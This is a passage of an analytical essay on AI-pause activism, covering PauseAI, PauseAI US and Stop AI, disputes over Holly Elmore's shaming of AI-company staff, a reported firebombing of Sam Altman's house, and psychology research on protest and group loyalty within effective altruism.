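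Richard Ngo has a different worry, about how AI safety groups look to outsiders. These groups raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and prefer to hire people who share their fears. Ngo thinks these may be sensible things to do, but in remarks quoted by Transformer, he said an observer can hardly tell them apart from deliberate power-seeking. He expects people to resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, however good the stated reasons. Informing the public should provoke less resistance than private deals do. But protesters don't avoid the problem entirely, since a pause would give somebody the power to decide which models are allowed to exist.

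PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a pause, has the most developed case for a mass movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes call such a movement a badly neglected way of making AI policy succeed. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, starts from the familiar point in political science that an industry with a lot at stake organises itself, while someone has to organise the public because its interest is spread thinly over millions of people. He argues that a pause is a clear demand these people can unite around, and that its precision makes it harder for a politician to take over the movement for some other purpose.

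One objection was that the White House had restricted Anthropic's model Fable in 2026 without waiting for a mass movement. Fournes conceded that it was too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure. He replied that one president can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international treaty would hurt a powerful industry and a government that wants to stay ahead. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the movement's success harder to measure, because that success would appear mainly in policies that last.

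PauseAI leaves the detailed work with officials to other organisations, so its plan is in principle compatible with Leicht's. But Leicht objects that the protesters' reputation will damage that of the experts. Some experts apparently share this concern, as Fournes says that people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle.

### Protest inside and outside the law

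According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Both forbid violence and illegal protest. PauseAI US has moved towards lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a participant's account, describes a conference in Washington where volunteers made signs, learned to lobby, met congressional staff and protested in front of the Capitol.

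Some members find even protest chants embarrassing. In the EA Forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one critic described a video of protesters chanting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were reckless. He called this juvenile and doubted that it would build useful relationships. He also recalled protesters calling the executives evil, but admitted that he might have misremembered when another user pointed out that the video didn't show this.

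Protesters also have trouble being precise. Elmore planned the February 2024 protest at OpenAI about six weeks ahead, as a general demonstration. When the story about OpenAI and the Pentagon broke, she added a "small ask", a limited demand that gives reporters something new to write about, to the "big ask" of a pause. The protest's press release confused the company's charter with its usage policy, and she kept the small ask even after correcting the error. On the night of the protest, Mikhail Samin sent her his written criticism, and she suggested changes and told him he could publish it.

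Elmore thought most onlookers would notice only the demand for a pause. If so, the mistake hardly misled them. But the smaller demand was meant for journalists, who were most likely to read the faulty press release. A campaigner who ties a protest to the news has to describe that news accurately, and Samin was entitled to insist on this even though the effective altruist community had no authority over Elmore's group.

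PauseAI lost two of its keenest members over its ban on breaking the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over wanting to use civil resistance, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI. In Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI similarly says that its leaders wouldn't allow the pair to take illegal action.

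In 2022 Reichstadter climbed a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In February 2025 police arrested him and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November someone working on the protesters' legal defence walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena, which made national news. San Francisco's jail booked Reichstadter again in early December for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

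By then Stop AI had split as well. Its new leadership wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. During an internal dispute in late 2025, he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Callers told police he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, though UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left that August amid disputes.

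PauseAI US and Stop AI had both expelled members who wanted to go further than the group allowed. Expulsion protects a group's reputation and shows other members that the rule is serious. But it doesn't change the expelled person's mind, and it may leave them with fewer friends to argue with them. Nobody can say whether Kirchner would have behaved better if he had stayed in PauseAI, where he could also have embarrassed or endangered more people.

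The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman as director of public engagement to reach people its researchers couldn't, but parted with him a little over two weeks later over remarks he had made on podcasts. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' offices to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language, and that he had meant people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the danger. The Center said the connotations of such statements didn't reflect its values.

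### A march and a firebomb

In March 2026 several of these factions protested together outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, at an event called Stop the AI Race, organised by Michaël Trazzi. Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI gave speeches, and members of Stop AI also came. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men. The protesters made a very moderate demand, asking the companies' chief executives to commit to a pause if everybody else did.

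Early on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk. Within two days, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. No court had tested the accusations against Moreno-Gama when Goldman reported on them on 15 April.

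His link with PauseAI was limited. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat service, two years earlier and posted 34 messages under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence and that he had never been a member. Elmore added that the server belonged to the international group and that he hadn't completed the steps for joining. She later told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that he had once received a warning on the server for a gloomy message. She also said he had gone there to talk about a pause "once or twice", which is hard to reconcile with 34 messages, though she admitted she didn't remember the number.

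Moreno-Gama had also found Stop AI's forum several months before the attack. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called the violence morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims. Outside the community, many people on Reddit and Instagram were delighted, and some wanted to pay the suspect's bail.

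Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, accepted that Elmore never advocated violence. But she argued that young, anxious followers who keep hearing that extinction is near can turn violent without anyone telling them to. Elmore replied to Shapira that if talking about danger makes speakers responsible for what listeners do, then critics who blame her for a firebombing would be responsible if a reader attacked her. She had received some frightening comments.

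Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that want regulation together with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring people's concerns could itself feed extremism, as it had with the Luddites. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent campaigns give people something other than violence to do. Protest groups could calm some followers while their message frightens others, and it's impossible to tell from a single suspect which effect is larger. Transformer noted that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe haven't led to the violence against oil executives that Weiss-Blatt's theory would predict.

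### Elmore's case for shame

Elmore thinks polite criticism doesn't work on people at AI companies. If she humbly asks an employee whether he has considered the risks, he'll say that he has thought about AI safety for ten years and explain why Anthropic has to build AI. She told Shapira that she has a better chance if she hits a sensitive spot and makes the employee look at his own motives. She thinks a good person will care about being part of the problem more than about being insulted.

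Shapira agrees with Elmore that such jobs are wrong, and he thinks she says things that other people don't dare to think. But he distinguishes between telling someone that a job is harmful and telling an audience what that person secretly wants. When Elmore said that the policy writer Dean Ball joined OpenAI because he couldn't get into Anthropic, for example, Shapira pointed out that she didn't know this. He thought a few of her guesses would be right, but that the wrong ones would give people a reason to ignore her good arguments. Elmore replied, "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on."

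This answer confuses doubt about whether a company's next model is safe with doubt about whether an employee is vain. It may well be reckless to give the company the benefit of the doubt, since a mistake could kill people. But giving it to the employee makes nobody less safe, because his job is just as harmful if he took it for noble reasons.

They also disagreed about punishment. In a blog post, Elmore had imagined a Nuremberg-style international court trying AI developers after a disaster and a pause. She told Shapira that it would be just to jail people who knowingly put others at such risk, though she mainly wanted them to imagine the trial and quit. Shapira preferred to pass a law and punish people who broke it afterwards.

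Elmore says that Eliezer Yudkowsky ended their relationship over her attacks on AI company employees. By her account, he compared the attacks several times to executing prisoners of war and told her, "I'm afraid what you will do if you have power in my movement." Only her side of that conversation is public. Like Elmore, Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, and he has little reason to protect the companies, so his objection is evidence that a person can dislike shaming and still support strict limits on AI.

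### Can making enemies increase the danger?

Andrew Critch thinks that some activism makes catastrophe more likely. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, he argues that enmity leads to conflict and conflict leads to catastrophe. He doesn't object to conflict as such, because people in conflict can still look for a deal, but he thinks enemies stop looking. If Alice believes that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants, she has no reason to look for one that would suit them both. His main example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

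Katja Grace's model of an arms race, in which building AI carries a 50% risk of destroying everything, helps show why this might matter. Suppose a player thinks the other side will refrain from building with probability *q*. With Grace's payoffs, building is worth 5*q* − 6 on average and refraining is worth 10*q* − 10, so refraining is better only if *q* is above 0.8. A player that is 85% sure of its rival's restraint should refrain. If somebody persuades it that the rival hates it, and its confidence drops to 75%, it should build. The payoffs are invented, but restraint that depends on trust can collapse after a fairly small loss of trust under other payoffs too.

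The argument applies best to talk that sets companies or governments against each other. It applies less well to Elmore's attacks on individuals, since an engineer she calls a sellout isn't deciding whether to trust a rival power. It fits her talk of trials better, because company leaders who expect to go to prison after a pause would have a reason to prevent one. A LessWrong commenter cited the old strategic advice to leave an opponent a way out. Elmore's partial answer is that prosecutors could offer to waive jail for developers who cooperate.

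Commenters on Critch's post argued that enmity can be one-sided, and that people who treat a company as a friend while it endangers them may be better off recognising this. One compared AI developers to a mad scientist experimenting on people without their consent, and said nobody should seek a mutually beneficial arrangement with such a person. Another thought that campaigners who can't call such people enemies won't convince anyone that they really fear extinction. A third worried about accuracy, because Altman and Amodei plainly dislike each other and people who plan for cooperation between their companies need to know that.

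A more sympathetic commenter suggested attacking the act rather than the person's identity, since someone told he is doing a terrible thing can stop doing it. But if he is called a murderer, he may decide he has nothing left to lose, or his friends may give up on talking to him.

### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US

PauseAI adopted a rule much like this one and applied it to Elmore in 2026. Its statement *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* cut ties with the American group's leaders. PauseAI said it would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on character, which it considered contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. It wanted to make it easy for people in AI safety to change their minds and support a pause.

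Hardly anyone who replied on LessWrong defended everything Elmore had done, but many disliked PauseAI's reasoning. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people need to know whom they can trust. Another thought organisations should stick to facts that anyone can check, such as a broken promise, and leave judgments of character to individuals, because a movement's members tend to repeat its official line and no organisation can know what is in a stranger's mind. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the name to do it, but that he wasn't endorsing every one of its reasons.

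Commenters also disagreed about Elmore's imagined trials. One thought that calling for a Nuremberg trial of all company staff, including safety researchers, was close to calling for state violence, and that it would end any chance of those researchers writing papers for PauseAI to show politicians. Another replied that civilised countries hold trials instead of using violence, and that people who endanger everyone on earth should be tried under existing law.

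A man who works on AI safety wrote that Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery, and that he was tired of being compared to such people for attending a conference that dozens of other LessWrong users also attended. Another reader defended Elmore in the original quarrel because she had taken literally a friendly message about AI companies that the man later said was a joke, but this doesn't excuse the comparison.

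Funders may have influenced PauseAI's decision. A commenter said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to pay for advocacy or for anything resembling a call to violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes by fictional characters. He thought this had made PauseAI overcautious. He was specific about the fund's rules but was guessing about PauseAI's motives, and similar guesses had gotten Elmore into trouble.

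### What experiments on protest found

Elmore's defenders often argue that she makes everyone else look moderate. Shapira, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, wrote that when she goes further than anybody else, people like him feel freer to criticise company staff. PauseAI US similarly says it expects its demand for a pause to do most of its good by making milder safety measures more acceptable. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. Radicals can also reduce that support by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

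Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, tested how extreme protest affects support for the movement that uses it. In six experiments, people read about or watched protests by movements including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump campaigners. Some saw ordinary protest and others saw extreme protest, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six, extreme protest reduced support for the movement, and in five it also reduced support for the cause. The effect mostly did not depend on people's politics or their earlier views on the issue. People judged the extreme actions immoral and so identified less with the protesters. The dilemma is that such actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which milder protest often fails to do.

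In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the tactics or agenda of a second group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

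For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the researchers couldn't choose at random who heard about the protest, so something else may have drawn people's attention to both groups.

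These results are consistent, since a group that blocks a road can make itself unpopular and still help a politer group with the same aims. The results are less encouraging for PauseAI US than one might expect, because it has a radical demand but lawful tactics, and in the 2022 experiments only radical tactics helped the moderates. Stop AI, which blocks doors, is closer to the kind of group that helped them, though it is far milder than a group that destroys property.

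None of the three studies was about AI, and the public may react differently to AI protest. Many Americans already distrust AI companies, and Elmore says that 60 to 80% support her group's aims, depending on the question. If most people agree with a cause but consider it a low priority, a protest that annoys them but reminds them of it may do more good than it would for a cause that still needs converts. This is speculation, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply by showing people descriptions of AI protests in the same kind of experiment.

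### Why colleagues may not react like the public

We wouldn't learn much about shaming from even a good study of AI protest. The people in these experiments were strangers to the protesters and lost nothing by approving or disapproving. Elmore is asking people to give up a salary, a team and possibly their plans for life. They may know her personally, and they can answer back, and their friends will hear their side.

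The contrast that helps moderates also depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. PauseAI and PauseAI US have almost the same name, and one commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* realised that he had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group had done. He is only one person, but he reads LessWrong and follows these disputes, so less attentive people have probably made the same mistake. Small networks add to the confusion, since the same people attend each other's protests and apply to the same funders.

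Average opinion also matters less in a small network. Moving 3% of the British public towards Friends of the Earth is an achievement. But among a few hundred senior safety researchers, the campaign might do more good by persuading two respected people to resign than by slightly improving everyone's opinion, and more harm by losing one person who would have testified for a treaty. A survey of average attitudes could miss both effects.

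Shaming could also work even if it makes the person doing it unpopular. It is meant to make a job less socially acceptable, and a graduate who can't stand Elmore may still turn down an offer from Anthropic because he dreads her posts. But the disapproval has to be common enough to have this effect. If ten friends congratulate him and one stranger calls him a sellout, he may just stop reading the stranger's posts. One reader in the LessWrong discussion thought AI research would have to become taboo before any shutdown could last, which would require disapproval from far more people than Elmore.

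Elmore argues that her call-outs also bring in donations and volunteers. That may be true, but an attack can please donors without persuading its target. When a commenter asked for an argument that harsh moral condemnation shifts opinion, and doubted that it had worked for animal advocates, Shapira said he had only personal observation. Another defender cited a rough consensus among scholars that radical flanks work, but admitted he hadn't looked into the research himself. A better test would be to ask people who had recently accepted, refused or left jobs at AI companies whether public criticism affected their decision, including people who had never spoken about it publicly.

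## Do shared identity and group loyalty explain the reactions?

Real quarrels differ in too many ways for psychologists to isolate the effect of loyalty, so they run experiments that change one thing at a time. For example, they might show people the same criticism and change only the critic's nationality. The experiments below didn't involve effective altruists, but they give some idea of how group membership can affect people's reactions.

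Much of this research starts from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. They proposed that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. In one well-known type of experiment, researchers sort strangers into groups on a trivial pretext, such as their taste in paintings, then ask them to share out rewards. People tend to favour their own group, and sometimes accept a smaller reward for it to widen its lead over the other. Members of the AI safety community share houses, employers and a fear of human extinction, so they are probably prone to the same favouritism.

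A member could feel loyal to effective altruism, to Anthropic, to the campaign for a pause or to a few friends. If "loyalty" can mean any of these, it can explain almost any quarrel after the fact. It is more useful to work out what reactions each experiment would lead us to expect, then look for them.

### Critics from inside and outside

People accept criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read a script in which somebody criticised or praised Australia. Readers tolerated the criticism well if they thought the speaker was Australian, but became defensive if they thought the speaker was foreign. The same happened when the group was university students. In another experiment, people saw a member's criticism as more legitimate and constructive than an outsider's.

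In a 2004 University of Queensland news release, Matthew Hornsey said that foreign critics who had lived and worked in Australia for years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there.

This finding has held up well. Thürmer and McCrea confirmed it with 1,459 and 828 participants in two registered reports, which are studies whose plans a journal reviews before anyone collects data. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, then tested 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four comments about a nationality, all cruder than most comments on the EA Forum. One called a country's people dim-witted, and another called them cheats. Participants could then give the writer up to 12 lottery tickets. They received five tickets themselves, plus one for every two they gave, so anyone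 who gave the writer nothing missed out on six.

In all three countries, people rated criticism of their own nation as less constructive when it came from a foreigner, and they gave the foreigner fewer tickets. The differences were small, about a third of a standard deviation for the ratings and a fifth for the tickets.

Loyalty probably did not cause the reactions. Thürmer and colleagues found no reliable sign that people who cared more about their nationality reacted more strongly, as they should have if they were defending their nation. Canadian and Japanese participants also penalised foreigners for insulting somebody else's country, which loyalty would give them less reason to do. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, had already found that uninvolved bystanders disapprove of such criticism. In the three experiments of *Rules of engagement*,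 on public statements about the refugee crisis, people even marked down members of their own group for criticising outsiders. Many people apparently believe that everyone should criticise only their own side. The exception was the Chinese participants, whose reactions look more like loyalty because they defended their own country more strongly than the others did and mostly didn't punish insults to another one.

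Even readers with no special attachment to the group should therefore be more receptive to a member who criticizes working at AI companies than to a stranger who makes the same points. Nobody can check this directly, because no stranger has posted Holly Elmore's arguments word for word.

Reactions to criticism also depend on the audience. *Keeping it in-house* (de Bruijn, Hornsey and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders. In another experiment, critics who were members lost their usual advantage over outsiders when the audience was large and public. Anyone can read LessWrong and the EA Forum, and Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout on X, where most readers belong to neither community. The wish to keep things in-house could also help explain why influential people asked Oliver Habryka to delete posts, though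 they may have had other reasons.

### From "we" to "you"

The critics in the 2025 experiment differed in their pronouns as well as their nationality. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) explains that the supposed members wrote "we" and the supposed outsiders wrote "they". Readers may have been responding to the pronoun as much as to the flag above the comment. If so, a member who switches from "we" to "you" should lose some of the advantage of being a member.

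Post scores on the EA Forum allow a rough comparison. In 2025 a student asked there why effective altruists weren't publicly shaming AI researchers every day. The student suspected that many members secretly hoped for a job at Anthropic, and wondered whether Open Philanthropy's money had made the field go easy on the companies. Elmore was making similar charges that year, but the student mostly wrote "we". The student's post scored 75, while Elmore's April post telling company staff they were deluded scored 3.

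This is the expected result, but the pronoun was only one of several differences. The student asked questions, admitted having little confidence in the suspicion about money, and didn't order anyone to resign. One reply pointed out that "we" didn't fit every member, since someone who works on global health and doubts the danger from AI has no reason to shame AI researchers. Readers made much the same complaint about Elmore's "you", and someone with no feeling for effective altruism could have made it too. Elmore's accusation in June that the whole movement lacked courage also scored 39, which is hard to explain if readers had stopped seeing her as one of their own.

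The advantage of membership may even reverse when the criticism is personal. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* discusses an earlier experiment in which Rösler and colleagues falsely told people that others had judged them more negatively than positively. People reacted more emotionally and defensively if they thought the judgment came from their own group. Carlsmith might therefore mind "sellout" more from someone who had spent ten years in his movement than from a stranger, even if strangers who criticize the movement in general get no better a hearing than members do.

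### Black sheep

Group members are also thought to judge offenders in their own group more harshly than offenders in other groups. In 1988 José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgian students to rate likeable and unlikeable students, some Belgian and some North African. The students rated the likeable Belgians highest and the unlikeable Belgians lowest, with both groups of North Africans in between. The usual explanation of this "black sheep effect" is that people condemn a bad member of their group to protect its reputation.

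It is tempting to apply this to Mechanize, since the members who felt betrayed were those who had thought of its founders as allies.

The effect may not be real, however. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments that tested for it with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In one, Americans read about a brawl at the 2016 Olympics that either American or Australian basketball fans had started. Over the six experiments, people judged offenders from their own group and from other groups almost identically, with an average difference of a hundredth of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06). Earlier researchers had often used very small samples, such as a 1998 experiment with 37 people split among four groups. Bonetto and colleagues didn't preregister their work or copy the original procedures exactly,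 so the effect might still exist in some settings, but their results are a good reason not to assume that it operates in Berkeley.

The brawling fans also hadn't broken any promise to the people who judged them. Critics of Mechanize believed, rightly or wrongly, that the founders had accepted help and then used it against the people who gave it. Most people are angrier with a friend who does this than with a stranger who owed them nothing, whether or not they are worried about their group's image.

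Together, these theories can also explain too much. One can cite Hornsey if readers welcome a member's criticism and Marques if they turn on the member. The findings are compatible, because Hornsey studied people who criticise and Marques studied people who behave badly. But Elmore's opponents think she does both, so the theories would fit any reaction to her.

### Resenting the vegetarian

People can dislike someone for having stricter morals than they do. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous" or "annoying". The students thought vegetarians were slightly more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to see a gap about nine times as large. Students who expected more condescension tended to choose more negative words (r = −0.52).

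A correlation can't show which came first, so Minson and Monin ran an experiment with 255 more students. Half of them considered how vegetarians would judge their morals, without hearing from any, and then rated vegetarians on traits such as intelligence and kindness. The other half did the ratings first. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are worse, the students who had thought about being judged rated vegetarians 3.79 on average, compared with 3.62 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

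The students who had been harder on vegetarians also defended meat-eating slightly less, scoring 4.92 against 5.15. Nobody had predicted this, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how each student had rated vegetarians. The order of the questions may also explain it, since students who rated vegetarians before the threat answered the questions about meat immediately after it, and so may have felt more need to defend themselves. If the result is real, it suggests that reproach can weaken people's support for what they do while making them dislike the person who reproaches them. Elmore hopes shaming will have a similar effect.

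The evidence for this theory is mixed. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat a 2008 study by Benoît Monin and colleagues. In the original study, people who had just accused a Black suspect in a line-up disliked someone who refused to choose and called the task offensive. The failed attempts did not test the study about vegetarians, but they are a reason to be careful with such a closely related idea.

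If resentment over anticipated reproach were important here, company staff would dislike colleagues who resign on principle, even polite ones. Jacob Coxon's resignation was a good test, because it implied something unflattering about everyone who stayed. Evan Hubinger and other colleagues may have grumbled in private, but they publicly agreed with him, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Some of the people who objected to Elmore had no company job to feel guilty about, and a few had given her money. She had also insulted people openly, which is enough to explain why they minded.

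### Loyal dissenters

Loyalty can make people speak up as well as keep quiet. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed that strongly attached members usually follow their group's norms, but challenge a norm when they think it is harming the group. Weakly attached members have less reason to object, and are more likely to drift away or go along with the norm. Packer's article did not include an experiment. He and Alison Chasteen later tested the theory on students and found support for it, but it has been tested less than Hornsey's finding.

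Several of the harshest critics, including Elmore and Habryka, had been devoted members, so it is unfair to treat their criticism as evidence that they never cared about the community.

But devoted members also know more about the community and have larger audiences, so one would hear more from them in any case. People who cared less and left quietly are missing from the record. The dissenters Packer describes want to save their group, whereas Habryka asked whether the community was doing so much harm that he should stop helping it grow. He and Elmore were mainly worried about the rest of humanity. A person who condemns a group for endangering everyone may be loyal to something larger, or may simply have concluded that the group is wrong.

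### What if members just disagree?

Differing beliefs about AI companies and campaign tactics can explain most of the public arguments without group loyalty. Someone who thinks Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe will naturally congratulate Carlsmith, and someone who thinks Anthropic is the company most likely to kill everyone will be appalled. People who believe that insults drive away allies will object to Elmore's insults whether or not they have friends at AI companies. The best evidence for this is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, PauseAI and Mikhail Samin, who all oppose the companies, have criticised how Elmore campaigns.

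Honest disagreement is a poorer explanation of what some people did in private, because someone who merely thinks a post or paper is mistaken can publish a reply. The people who asked Habryka to delete posts hadn't first posted a counterargument. According to Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, some colleagues tried to stop their paper mainly because they feared it would offend funders.

The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a researcher's best friend joins Anthropic, and over the next year the researcher comes to believe that Anthropic is good for the world. The belief is sincere, but the researcher may not know whether it came from the friend's inside knowledge of the company or from not wanting to think badly of the friend.

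One could test whether loyalty affects the reactions by asking members for their opinion of each company every few months and recording where their friends work. If it does, members' opinion of a company should rise after a friend joins it, compared with similar members who read the same news but have no friend there. Bad news about a friend's employer should also change their opinion less than equally bad news about another company. If members are just weighing evidence, those who started with the same beliefs should react alike, unless a friend has told them something new.

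An experiment could isolate the effect of membership more cleanly. Researchers would describe an invented AI company to members of the community, keeping its products, safety record and promises the same but varying whether its founders were long-standing effective altruists or strangers to the movement. Loyalty should make participants kinder to the effective altruists while the company behaves well, and possibly harsher if it breaks a promise. The researchers would also have to ask how safe participants expected each company to be, because participants might reasonably treat the founders' background as evidence of how the company will behave.

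The experiment would need about 200 people, each reading both versions, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on lottery tickets. Denkenberger's poll had 39 voters, but a movement this size could realistically recruit 200, and the experiment would cost very little compared with what the community spends on other research.

### "A bit of an outdated term"

People can only be loyal to effective altruism if they still think of themselves as effective altruists, and some in influential positions say they don't. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on the movement and didn't identify with "that terminology", which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

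A member responded on the EA Forum with a list of Anthropic's ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Three of effective altruism's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic. At the time, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell both sat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The member accused Anthropic of a lack of candour, in words that echoed the OpenAI board's complaint about Sam Altman, and said the episode made it harder to trust the company when more was at stake.

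One reader defended the two women, counting only 44 words in the quotations and arguing that a charitable pledge from more than ten years ago doesn't make someone part of today's movement. An Anthropic employee, who called himself an effective altruist and knew many others at the company, thought the quotations were misleading on their own but had some sympathy for people whom journalists quote out of context. He also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists.

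The post scored 283, slightly more than Elmore's 2023 argument for public campaigning, so Forum readers evidently don't automatically protect Anthropic from criticism. But this post accused the company's leaders of disowning effective altruism, so loyalty to the movement could have made it popular. One commenter worried that if people take staff and money from a shared pool without acknowledging it, others will stop contributing. Concern for honesty would explain the votes equally well. To tell these explanations apart, one could ask whether readers would have been as annoyed if Amodei had exaggerated her ties to the movement, which would have been just as dishonest but much more flattering to it.

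Many others call themselves "EA-adjacent", which acknowledges a connection to effective altruism without claiming membership. Social identity theory offers an explanation, since people who draw self-respect from a group have a reason to leave when its reputation falls, if leaving is easy. Effective altruism's reputation fell when FTX collapsed, and anyone can stop using the label. A commenter on the post about Anthropic thought that people distancing themselves had done much of the damage to that reputation. Each person who drops the label avoids some embarrassment, but leaves fewer people using it whom others would be glad to be associated with. The commenter added that he was proud to be an effective altruist.

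Using the name "effective altruism" became riskier in September 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

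Hornsey's work suggests that members would reject such attacks from outsiders, and they might also become less willing to criticise each other in public while officials are looking for statements to use against them. There is little sign of this reluctance so far. Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public the same month, and he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic in November. The officials were also attacking the fear of AI, which Anthropic's staff and the protesters share, so the attacks gave neither group much reason to defend the other.

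Surveys don't establish how many people still identify with the movement. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. People this similar may find it easy to think of themselves as one group. But these figures don't measure how strongly anyone identifies with the movement, and people who have given up the label are less likely to fill in a survey for effective altruists. Researchers could get better data by starting from lists of people who once attended conferences or received grants, and asking them whether they still use the name and how many of their close friends they met through the movement.

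If the name is fading, loyalty to "EA" becomes a less likely explanation for how people treat Anthropic's staff. Loyalty to colleagues, old housemates or the company doesn't depend on the name, so a person can find effective altruism embarrassing and still be unable to criticize someone from the Delano Avenue house.

### Manners as a shield

Users of the EA Forum and LessWrong are expected to interpret each other charitably, argue about claims and avoid personal attacks. The moderators' warning to Elmore showed that such rules restrict questioning motives more than arguing about risk. Someone who defends working at Anthropic can therefore obey every rule and still avoid the question a critic considers most important.

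Charitable readings can also keep evidence from accumulating. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are ten to one that a company is honest, then learns of five incidents like those in the calculation about Samin's post. Together, the incidents multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32, so the reader should now think there is about a three in four chance that the company is dishonest. But if the reader accepts an innocent explanation for each incident because it looks reasonable, and then forgets the incident, their estimate wrongly stays at one in eleven.

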